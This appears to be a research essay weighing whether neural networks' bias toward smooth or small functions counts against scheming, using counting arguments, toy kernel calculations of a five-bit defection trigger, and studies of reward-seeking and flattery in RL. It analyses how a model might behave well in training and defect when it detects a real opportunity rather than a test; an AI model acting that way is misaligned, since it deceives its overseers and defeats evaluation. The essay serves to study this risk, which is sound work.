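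## Does a bias toward smooth functions count against scheming?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use the bias toward smooth functions as evidence against scheming. A schemer has to behave well throughout training and then turn on its developers when subtle cues indicate that it has left the test environment and could get away with it. A small change in the input therefore produces a large change in behavior. If networks are biased against such functions, training should rarely produce a schemer.

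The essay makes this argument in two sentences, alongside two other brief points about inductive bias. One is that deep networks work like ensembles of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. The other is that nobody has given a plausible account of inductive bias that favors schemers. Hubinger partly agrees, arguing in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that schemers are at a disadvantage only in speed, because they need extra reasoning. But Hubinger expects developers to move away from any strong bias toward speed, because the smallest translation models that could fit their training data generalized worst.

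Belrose and Pope spend most of their essay arguing against the counting argument. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of 25% for a narrower class of systems.

### The parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope first apply the counting argument to overfitting, where we know the answer. A network that generalizes has to compute something fairly specific on unseen inputs, while one that overfits can do almost anything there. The counting argument therefore implies that we should expect SGD to find a network that overfits, because there are "more" of them.

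Their example is the addition of two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on 992 of the pairs. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. If we picked one of these functions uniformly at random, its chance of getting at least half of the other answers right would have about 185 million zeros after the decimal point. Yet networks trained on this problem generalize.

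Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These poisoned networks classified the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on test data. Their weights were usually close to those that SGD finds without the extra reward, so SGD passes near many bad solutions and still reaches a good one.

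Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favor any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. One of their examples is Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

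In May 2026, participants in an online discussion applied the paradox to AI goals. One argued that we have no basis for choosing how to spread probability over goals, so counting them easily leads to overconfidence. Another replied that friendly goals get a tiny share of the probability under almost any distribution, unless someone deliberately builds in a preference for them. The first answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but it is not hard to set up a selection process that favors legs. We would need to know how strongly training selects for friendly goals, and we can't learn that by counting goals.

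### Counting parameter settings instead

Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments had always counted parameter settings, or else bit strings, as in Solomonoff induction. Alex Turner reports this in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 essay that grew out of a draft by Belrose and Pope.

The parody fails if we count the random tapes that contain each program. Suppose we fill a long tape with T random bits and run whatever program it contains. If a program for addition takes ℓ bits, the other T − ℓ bits can be anything, so 2^(T−ℓ) tapes contain it. A lookup table must contain the 992 correct training answers at about 14.3 bits each, or roughly 14,200 bits. Its entries for unseen pairs can be anything, but so can the bits after the addition program, so those free entries give lookup tables no advantage. Any addition program much shorter than 14,200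 bits appears on far more tapes than all the lookup tables combined.

Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A long list of arbitrary goals corresponds to a short program that leaves the goal open and uses whatever bits come next. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 100 bits to specify what the developers want and 20 bits to specify "pursue whatever comes next over the long term". Schemers then occupy 2⁸⁰ times as many possible input tapes as training saints.

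A lookup table also has to store each training answer, while a schemer that can plan will work out the rewarded answer from almost any long-term goal. Byrnes therefore takes the ability to plan and deceive as given. He accepts that counting is evidence against a network having this ability, but the debate concerns powerful AI systems, in which training has already produced it. He also concedes that counting gives negligible evidence for doom if we have other reasons to think such scheming is unrealistic, as with the CoinRun agents.

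This answers the parody, but the tape model may have little to do with neural networks. Turner points out that counting parameter settings requires knowing what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. According to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Hubinger agrees that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make such arguments effectively. In the original exchange, Belrose suggested using the NNGP or the NTK as the prior. Hubinger liked the idea but thought it would be hard to connect such low-level priors to a high-level property like deception.

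Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to measure volumes of this kind. They move a trained network's weights in random directions until the outputs change by more than a set amount. From how far the weights moved, they estimate the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in the region around the network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was 1 in 10^360,000,000.

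They also compared an ordinary image network with a poisoned one. The poisoned network's region was larger for much of training but became the smaller of the two at about the time it began to overfit. This fits Hubinger's reply, since overfitted functions can be more numerous while each takes up less of parameter space. But the method measures the region around a single network. To compare schemers with training saints, we would have to add up the regions for every goal and every way of implementing it. The counting argument depends on schemers having many more such regions. Scherlis and Belrose mention detecting scheming only as a hope for the future.

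### A trigger with five conditions

The smoothness argument does not depend on any of this counting, and we can test it directly with a toy kernel. The kernel is an invented illustration and does not come from a real network. Its inputs are 30 bits, each +1 or −1, and its prior variance is split equally among the parities of degree 0 to 5. Each degree gets 1/6 of the variance, shared among C(30, k) parities, so a parity of degree k has the eigenvalue

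λ_k = 1 / (6 × C(30, k))

A function with coefficients a_S then has the squared norm

6 × Σ C(30, |S|) a_S²

where |S| is the number of bits in the parity. Half the squared norm is the prior's penalty, the amount by which it lowers the function's log density. A function that copies one bit has a squared norm of 6 × 30 = 180. One that always outputs +1 has a squared norm of 6.

Let +1 stand for good behavior and −1 for defection. The schemer outputs +1 unless five particular bits are all 1:

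f = 1 − (1/16)(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)(1 + x₄)(1 + x₅)

Multiplying this out gives a constant of 15/16 and 31 parities with coefficients of −1/16. Five of these have degree 1, ten have degree 2, ten have degree 3, five have degree 4 and one has degree 5. The squared norm is

(6/256) × (225 + 5×30 + 10×435 + 10×4,060 + 5×27,405 + 142,506) ≈ 7,614

This squared norm is 42 times that of the function that copies one bit. The product of all five bits accounts for 44% of the schemer's squared norm, despite making up only 1/256 of its mean square. The gap between the two functions widens with more inputs. With 60 bits instead of 30, the one-bit function would have a squared norm of 360 and the schemer about 194,000.

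Suppose training covers every input on which the five bits are not all 1, always with the target +1. Functions in this kernel's range that fit all these cases can differ only in their output on triggered inputs, which is a single number. The posterior for that number has a mean of almost exactly 1 and a standard deviation of 0.023. The probability of a negative output is therefore below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, so Belrose and Pope's argument works about as well as it could in this setting.

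If we add a 31st input that is +1 when the five bits are all 1 and −1 otherwise, the schemer can output the opposite of this input. The squared norm is 6 × 31 = 186, so the switch is now as smooth as any other function of one bit.

We can repeat the training with the same cases and targets. The new input is always −1 in training, so the data only weakly constrain the output when that input is +1. At a triggered input, the posterior mean is 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so the probability of a negative output is about 4%. Consistent defection is much less likely. The probability that the average output over all triggered inputs is negative is about two in 100 million, which is still hundreds of orders of magnitude higher than before.

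Good behavior is still the most likely result, because nothing in training favors using the new input. The percentages also depend on an invented kernel, so they are not estimates of how often real systems would scheme. But they show how much the smoothness argument depends on the kernel's inputs.

Even without the extra input, 7,614 may overstate the penalty. If only the sign of the output matters, the function 4 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) is enough, since it equals −1 when all five bits are 1 and is at least 1 otherwise. Its squared norm is 6 × (16 + 5 × 30) = 996, about an eighth of the penalty for the exact function.

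### Smoothness by other measures

Theorists often measure the smoothness of a function of bits by its sensitivity instead of a kernel norm. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. A function that copies one bit has an average sensitivity of 1. For the five-bit trigger, the 1/32 of inputs that match the trigger have a sensitivity of 5, the 5/32 that are one flip away have a sensitivity of 1, and the rest have a sensitivity of 0. The average is 10/32, or about 0.31.

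| Bits in the trigger | Share of inputs that trigger it | Squared norm in the toy kernel | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 180 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 744 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2,049 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4,352 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 7,614 | 0.31 |

Each condition added to the trigger makes the switch less smooth by the kernel's measure, but lowers its average sensitivity because the trigger fires less often. This difference matters if developers try to catch schemers with fake opportunities to defect. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger guesses that training on such cases would mostly teach a schemer to wait for stronger evidence that an opportunity is real. In the toy model, this means adding conditions to the trigger. A kernel-like bias would disfavor this change more with each added condition, while a bias toward low average sensitivity would not.

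Random transformers provide evidence for a bias toward low sensitivity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) proves that almost every randomly drawn transformer has some inputs with zero sensitivity once the inputs are long enough. The guaranteed number of such inputs grows as a power of the input length, with an exponent that depends on the model's dimension and depth. A Boolean function picked uniformly at random has only about a 63% chance of having even one such input, so the bias is a property of transformers. In experiments with four ways of drawing the initial weights, the sensitivities were heavily skewed toward zero, and the bias persisted after training.

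In the long-input limit, the theorem excludes parities and functions that copy a single bit, because every input to these functions has positive sensitivity. It does not exclude the five-bit trigger, since 26/32 of its inputs have a sensitivity of zero. The trigger therefore does better than the one-bit function on this test, the reverse of the kernel's ranking. But passing the test does not make a function easy to learn, and failing it matters only for long inputs. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit of moderately long inputs.

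Larger language models can also depend heavily on a few parts of their input. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) measured how strongly each of 256 input tokens (units of text) influenced the output of GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa. Only five to ten tokens each carried at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they carried at least half. The first and last tokens consistently had the most influence. A general preference for simple functions has evidently not prevented these models from responding strongly to a handful of tokens.

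Haris and colleagues also estimate that at most about 2% of the weight of these models' outputs, and of BERT's, lies in high-degree patterns. A rare switch could fit within that share. A trigger that requires 20 particular bits changes the output on only about one random input in a million, so it barely affects averages over inputs. Such a switch can still have a large kernel norm, because the norm divides each coefficient's square by a prior variance that can be tiny.

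Belrose and Pope's argument is better supported when the cue is unreliable. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers that see noisy inputs but have to learn the function that labeled the clean inputs. The best predictor for the noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true function, and a model biased toward low sensitivity tends to learn that predictor instead. In tests on 3,200 random functions of a few bits, transformers tended to do worse as this gap in sensitivity grew. In the case of the five-bit trigger, if noise flips each bit more than 13% of the time, the true bits are probably not all 1 even when they all appear to be. The best guess is then always +1, and a learner that always guesses +1 never learns the switch.

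### Whether the network already has the cue

The strength of the smoothness argument therefore depends on which features a network has when the switch would have to form. The argument is strong if the cue is a complicated combination of the kernel's own inputs, such as raw bits or tokens. It weakens considerably once the network has learned a feature for the cue, because that feature can play the role of the 31st input. The modular addition experiments showed that networks do learn features their starting kernels lack.

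Training may build the relevant feature even in a system that never schemes, because a capable assistant has to tell a practice exercise from a request with real consequences and know which tools and permissions it has. If schemers and aligned models need much the same world model, as Hubinger assumes, then both already have most of what they need to recognize an opportunity to scheme, and a schemer only has to connect that knowledge to its behavior.

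A schemer still has to use the feature at the right moments. Carlsmith lists this among the extra reasoning that schemers need, since they have to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. This objection concerns computation rather than smoothness, and a model that already tracks its situation for other reasons may need little extra computation to make the check.

For a language model, the relevant kernel is the one after pretraining. A model that represents "this is a test" as one strong feature could change its behavior based on that feature with a small penalty. If it had to infer this from hundreds of weak clues, the penalty could be large, and the bias toward smooth functions would be a real obstacle to scheming.

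## Can a prior over functions say anything about internal goals and world models?

A prior over functions covers only a model's outputs, and quite different computations can produce the same outputs. The prior therefore doesn't determine facts about a model's internal workings, such as whether it represents "this is a test" as a single feature.

Take the majority vote of three bits. One network adds up the bits and outputs the sign of the total. Another compares the first two bits, outputs their common value if they agree, and outputs the third bit if they don't. Both give the same answers on all eight inputs, so a prior over functions gives them one joint probability, which is a sum over every way of computing the function:

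P(f) = Σₘ P(f, computed by mechanism m)

The NNGP and the mean-field prior both start as distributions over weights, and the weights determine the mechanism as well as the function. We lose the information about mechanisms when we add up the probabilities of all the weight settings that give the same outputs.

Differences that don't affect the outputs can still affect what a network learns next. Consider a linear network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, where neuron i has incoming weight aᵢ and output weight bᵢ:

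f(x) = b₁a₁x₁ + b₂a₂x₂

Network A has a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0. Network B is the same except that a₂ = 1, so one of its neurons responds to x₂ but has an output weight of zero. Both networks compute f(x) = x₁, but their tangent kernels differ:

A: 2x₁x₁′

B: 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′

Suppose a small training step lowers the output at (1, 1). In network A the output at (1, −1) falls by the same amount, and in network B by only a third as much. With further training, B can learn to treat the two inputs differently. A can never learn to use x₂ by gradient descent, because the two weights that connect x₂ to the output are both zero and neither receives a gradient. If x₂ marks a real chance to defect, both networks currently ignore it, but further training could lead B to act on it.

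### What a scheming argument needs

Carlsmith's definition of scheming has two parts. The first is a prediction that the system will act against its developers when it has a good enough chance. The second is an explanation of why the system does well in training, which is that it expects to gain power by doing so.

A prior over functions can rank the predicted behaviors if someone writes them down. With a GP prior, we can make one list of good answers and one of bad answers for situations that offer a chance to defect, add the training targets to each list, and compare the lists by yᵀK⁻¹y as before. In the two-point example, the NNGP makes an output of +1 at the test point more than 30 times as likely as −1. The toy calculation with the five-bit trigger worked the same way, since it stipulated which output counted as defection.

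A prior over functions cannot be used to determine why a model behaves as it does, because even complete knowledge of the function a model computes would leave its goal partly open. A model might fetch coins because it wants coins, or because it wants approval and believes that coins bring approval. If no input ever changes that belief, models with either goal give the same output on every input. Similarly, a planner that maximizes a quantity u makes exactly the same choices as one that maximizes 2u + 3.

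This may not matter much for a model whose weights never change again, because two models that give the same outputs on every input they could receive do the same harm. But the counting and simplicity arguments start from goals and use them to predict outputs. To check such an argument against a prior over functions, we would have to know which functions each goal produces.

Researchers can distinguish some motives by changing a model's beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned each version to believe that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. The method tests a motive by its effect on behavior, but fine-tuning changes the weights,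 so the method measures how a network responds to more training. Networks that compute the same function, as A and B do, can respond differently.

The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

### Why eigenfunctions don't capture deception

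*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, which came out of a 2022 research program under John Wentworth, concluded that its computed prior unfortunately meant "not too much" for alignment. The obstacle, as already mentioned, was that nobody knew how to translate "is this network deceptive?" into a statement about eigenfunctions.

The eigenfunctions depend on the distribution of inputs and not on the labels, as a co-author of the post explained in the comments. More realistic inputs would produce patterns other than sine waves, but the difficulty would remain. Whether an output is deceptive depends on what the model knows and what its developers want, and neither enters the calculation. Deceptive and honest functions are both combinations of eigenfunctions.

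The post suggests a more modest use. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, so we could check whether it treats a lion in the snow as closer to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass. That would help predict whether a classifier relies on the animal or the background. It seems possible in principle to compare tests with real opportunities to defect in the same way.

Even the simple predictions can be hard to get right. The same author later reported trying the calculation on a three-layer ReLU network trained on five points, whose curve had two small bumps. At one bump, the prior correctly favored a higher output than a straight line, but its most likely value was about 3, a spike that the network's curve did not have. At the other, it favored the wrong direction. The author suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a mistake in the code. Other experiments have found that wide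 networks follow the NTK formulas, so a mistake is plausible.

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* also describes a hoped-for proof that a given network is very unlikely to learn any algorithm from the family of bounded tree searches. Proving this is harder than predicting outputs, because a lookup table can reproduce the outputs of any search that always finishes.

Limits on a network's size help us infer what is inside it from its behavior. A table of the parity of every 30-bit string has about a billion entries, so a network with a few thousand weights that gets them all right cannot be storing the table. Likewise, a model that correctly answers far more questions than it has room to store must be working out the answers from something more compact. Its behavior and size alone therefore give us a reason to credit it with some kind of world model. The same reasoning is much less useful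 for identifying a goal, because the coin lover and the approval seeker can be about the same size.

### Predicting behavior without features

Commenters on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* objected that the kernel leaves out feature learning. A co-author replied that Bayesian learning, including the ideal case of Solomonoff induction, multiplies a prior by a likelihood for each hypothesis and never involves features. On this view, a prior that generalized as neural networks do would be a useful theory of generalization even if it contained no neurons, and feature learning could be how an efficient approximation to Bayesian learning works.

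The objector replied that pretraining on a related task helps because of learned features, so any prior that matched real networks would have to account for them at least implicitly. The objector is right about transfer, but the prior can be defined without reference to features, as a small example shows.

Suppose two tasks each have inputs x₁ and x₂, which can be +1 or −1. The label depends on the same input in both tasks, and that input is equally likely to be x₁ or x₂. Each task independently either copies the input or reverses it. The learner knows that the first task copies x₁, and it sees one example from the second task, (1, −1) with label +1. Since x₁ must be the relevant input, the second task also copies x₁, and the label at (1, 1) is certainly +1. Without the first task, the example would fit "copy x₁" and "reverse x₂" equally well, so the label at (1, 1) would be equally likely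 to be +1 or −1.

This learner transfers knowledge using only a prior over pairs of functions. A Gaussian process with the same covariances cannot. The copying and reversing cancel on average, so the covariance between outputs on different tasks is zero. For a Gaussian process, zero covariance means independence, so the first task gives no information about the second. The poor transfer of the infinite-width kernels therefore counts against Gaussian priors with fixed kernels, but not against priors over functions in general.

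The reply therefore works for behavior if training produces something like a Bayesian posterior, but gradient descent on all the layers generally does not. The reply also doesn't help with questions about mechanism, because a prior over functions contains no information about neurons and so can't be used to decide which ones to inspect.

### Hidden layers under random sampling

Mingard suggested in an online discussion that, even at infinite width, the distribution of functions might not determine what the hidden layers are like. If we draw random networks until one fits the data, the distribution of functions is the same as if we had trained only the last layer. But the hidden layers of the networks that fit might differ from those of an ordinary random network.

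This is false for the NNGP, as a network with one hidden layer shows. Given the hidden weights, the outputs on the training inputs are Gaussian, and their covariance is an average over the N hidden neurons. At infinite width, this average is the same for practically every draw of the hidden weights, so the training labels have the same likelihood under every typical hidden layer. By Bayes' rule, training then leaves the distribution of hidden layers unchanged, and only the output weights carry information about the data.

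At finite width, the average varies from draw to draw, so conditioning favors hidden layers whose kernel happens to suit the labels. Mingard's suggestion therefore holds in this case.

In the NNGP limit, then, a schemer and a training saint would have statistically identical hidden layers and differ only in their output weights. The limit does imply something about mechanism, but that implication contradicts what researchers find inside trained networks, where hidden neurons have clearly changed to perform useful computations.

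Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the kernel regime is useful even if it isn't accurate. Many safety plans assume that a network builds up structure slowly, so that someone can watch the dangerous parts develop. Christiano advises checking whether a plan would still work if everything were present at the start and training only changed the weights slightly. A plan to monitor individual neurons for the first sign of a deceptive circuit would fail this check, because no single neuron changes noticeably in the kernel regime.

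Christiano does not expect the kernel regime to describe practical training, which uses a lot of data relative to width and benefits from many steps. A safety method that worked for the NTK but not for networks in general would be only a hint. Christiano also does not see how alignment would be easier to solve for the NTK than for the general case, since much the same problem appears even in a random search over programs.

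### Features in the kernel after training

The tangent kernel distinguished network A from network B even though their outputs matched, so a kernel taken from a trained network might reveal something about that network's mechanism. Lin (2025) tested this in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*. Each eigenvector of the kernel assigns a number to every input in a data set, as a feature does. Lin conjectures that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues align with the features the network has learned.

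The conjecture goes beyond the theory of the lazy regime. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025), a shorter account of the work, distinguishes the kernel at initialization, which the infinite-width theory uses, from the kernel at the end of training. The networks Lin studied were not in the lazy regime.

In one test, Lin trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add a and b modulo 29, using 70% of the 841 pairs, and then computed the kernel. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th. The known solution uses sines and cosines in a and b and, after the next layer, in a + b and a − b. Each of these four families has 28 members, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies, so two families have 56 members and all four have 112.

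Lin compared two sets of patterns by adding up the squared inner products between them. A score of 28 means that a family of waves lies entirely inside a block of eigenvectors. The top 56 eigenvectors scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and the next 56 scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

The top block was already there before training, but its match with the waves shows only that the kernel favors functions of a single number. The 28 waves in *a* span every function of *a* whose average is zero, so any other complete set of such functions would have matched the block equally well. Lin's suggestion that one could perhaps have predicted the use of waves from this block therefore seems too generous. The block containing the sums and differences, which is the one that matters for addition, appeared only with training. Its overlap with the waves in *a* + *b* grew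 fastest around the time the network started to generalize.

A one-layer transformer gives a more specific match. It uses only a few frequencies, which vary from run to run. One run used two frequencies, which give four waves in a + b. The top five eigenvectors for its output layer scored 3.97 out of 4 for matching those waves, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. An infinite-width kernel is the same for every random start, so it could not have predicted which two frequencies this run would use.

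Lin's last test used Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, and 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The next word after each passage belonged to one of eight parts of speech. For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors and, for comparison, the top 25 principal components of the model's activations. Lin used half the passages to choose the best direction for each grammatical feature and the other half to score it. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it.

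| Feature of the next word | Kernel eigenvector | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features, all except third person, but mostly by small margins. Lin notes that the results are correlational, since nobody has changed a network along one of these directions to see whether its behavior changes accordingly.

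These experiments suggest that a trained network's kernel holds information about what the network has learned, but they do not show that a prior could have predicted it from random weights. Searching for deception this way would also require passages labeled as deceptive or honest. Standard software can easily supply grammar labels, but it is harder to get examples of a capable model deceiving people in earnest.

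### What a penalty on network size implies

The mean-field prior connects more naturally to mechanisms, because it penalizes a function roughly by the size of the network needed to compute it. Between a scheming policy and an honest one, the prior would therefore favor whichever needs the smaller network.

Under this prior, even tiny differences in size can be decisive. In Vaintrob and Hänni's construction, a wide network imitates a small one, and each neuron added to a layer of the small network adds one number that every neuron in the wide one must match. Matching it to within 1% takes at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per neuron in the wide network. If that bound were exact, one extra neuron in the small network would make a function 10²⁰⁰⁰ times less likely at a width of 1,000. The true figure could be far smaller, but even 0.1 nats per neuron would be decisive at that width.

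This changes how we should read Carlsmith's estimate that a simpler goal saves a schemer at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. In Carlsmith's account, simplicity could matter because a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which raises reward, or because training favors simple functions from the start. If only freed capacity matters, 50 parameters are negligible. But the estimate counts one parameter per bit, and under a prior that halves with each added bit, a 50-bit saving favors the simpler goal by about 10¹⁵ to 1.

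Carlsmith notes that the extra reasoning schemers have to do might take parameters too, which would count against any parameters their goals save. A neuron that takes input from 1,000 others has 1,000 incoming weights. If scheming needed even one such neuron that an honest model could do without, and all its incoming weights counted, that neuron would add 20 times the largest number of parameters the schemer's goal could save.

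On the other hand, scheming may not need any new neurons. A capable model already predicts the consequences of its actions, and a schemer could use the same planning procedure for a more distant goal. An honest model might need something extra too, such as a mechanism that keeps its goals from extending past the episode. Settling the dispute would then require knowing how much computation scheming adds to what a capable model already does, and nobody has measured that.

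Rare triggers do not cost much by this measure. With inputs of +1 and −1, a single ReLU neuron is enough to implement the five-bit trigger:

f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 4)

The output is −1 when all five bits are 1, and +1 otherwise. A trigger with 20 conditions also takes one neuron, with 19 in place of 4, but the smoothness penalty rose steeply with each added condition.

The mean-field theorem has another gap here because it averages error over all inputs. A 20-bit trigger fires so rarely that the mean squared difference between this function and one that always outputs +1 is only about 0.000004. If the error tolerance is much larger than that, a network that never defects counts as a good approximation of one that does, so the prior cannot distinguish them.

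A network of fixed depth may need many more neurons for long chains of reasoning than for short ones. But a language model that writes out its reasoning runs the same network again for every token, so it can reason for longer without getting bigger. Its developers could then read some of that reasoning.

A strong preference for small size also leads to an odd prediction about schemers' goals. Carlsmith points out that if training selects hard for simple goals and its path doesn't matter, we should expect schemers to have the simplest long-term goal available. If that were "maximize hydrogen", a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with that goal. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, partly because the path probably does matter.

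### Modeling traits directly

Some researchers avoid translating functions into goals by starting with the traits they care about. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that alignment research needs concepts that better match what happens in training. Betley proposes the cognitive pattern as the unit, meaning a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate.

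Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for explaining why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. Its Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the training pressures behind the change, so that researchers can test claims they now mostly argue about in words. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

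Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a related equation in a few lines. Let s be how strongly a response shows a trait, T the average of s over the model's responses, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance is positive if training makes responses with the trait more likely, whether or not the reward depends on the trait. For example, suppose 20% of responses flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.2 and the probability of all others by 0.95. The covariance is 0.04, and the share of flattering responses rises to 24%.

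The other term covers changes in how strongly the same response shows the trait. For traits visible in the text, this term is zero, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever model wrote it. For traits inside the network, it can take any value, because training may move or rotate the direction that represents a concept. To prevent this when measuring an internal trait, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they measured. The trait-level theory therefore still has a gap between function and mechanism, in the form of a term that is hard to interpret.

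They tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another wrong answer. Over 100 training steps, the sum of the covariances closely followed the measured changes in this difference.

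The equation is an identity, so the close match mainly shows that the sampling was good enough. To calculate ω, Soubki and colleagues needed the model from after each step. A forecast would require ω in advance, and a tangent kernel can supply it for a small step. Let π(a|x) be the probability of response a to prompt x, and let Aᵢ be how far the reward of sampled response i exceeded the average. Plain policy-gradient training, a simple form of reinforcement learning, then gives to first order

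ln ω(x, a) = η Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ln π(a|x)·∇ln π(aᵢ|xᵢ)

The product of gradients is a tangent kernel for log-probabilities, computed at the model's current weights. It determines how a reward for one response changes the probability of another, including responses that never appeared in training. The kernel could therefore help predict how a trait spreads, if we recompute it as the model changes and can score the trait in the model's responses.

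Trait-level models still need a starting probability. The toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026), for example, takes the prior probability of reward-seeking reasoning as an input. Lowering this prior may not prevent reward-seeking, because more diverse training can compensate. On a log-log plot of the prior against training diversity, the boundary between reward-seeking and its absence is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the prior multiplies the diversity needed for reward-seeking by about the same factor.

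Bayesian conditioning would give a different rule. Suppose a general habit of seeking reward has prior probability p, and each environment also has its own specific habit that earns the reward, with prior probability q. If the specific habits are independent, earning reward in n environments without the general habit requires all n of them, which has prior probability qⁿ. The general habit is therefore more probable once p is greater than qⁿ. For q = 0.1, this takes more than six environments if p is one in a million, and more than seven if p is one in ten million. At this q, each tenfold drop in p adds one environment to the number needed rather than multiplying it. Experiments that varied both the starting probability and the number of environments could distinguish these rules.
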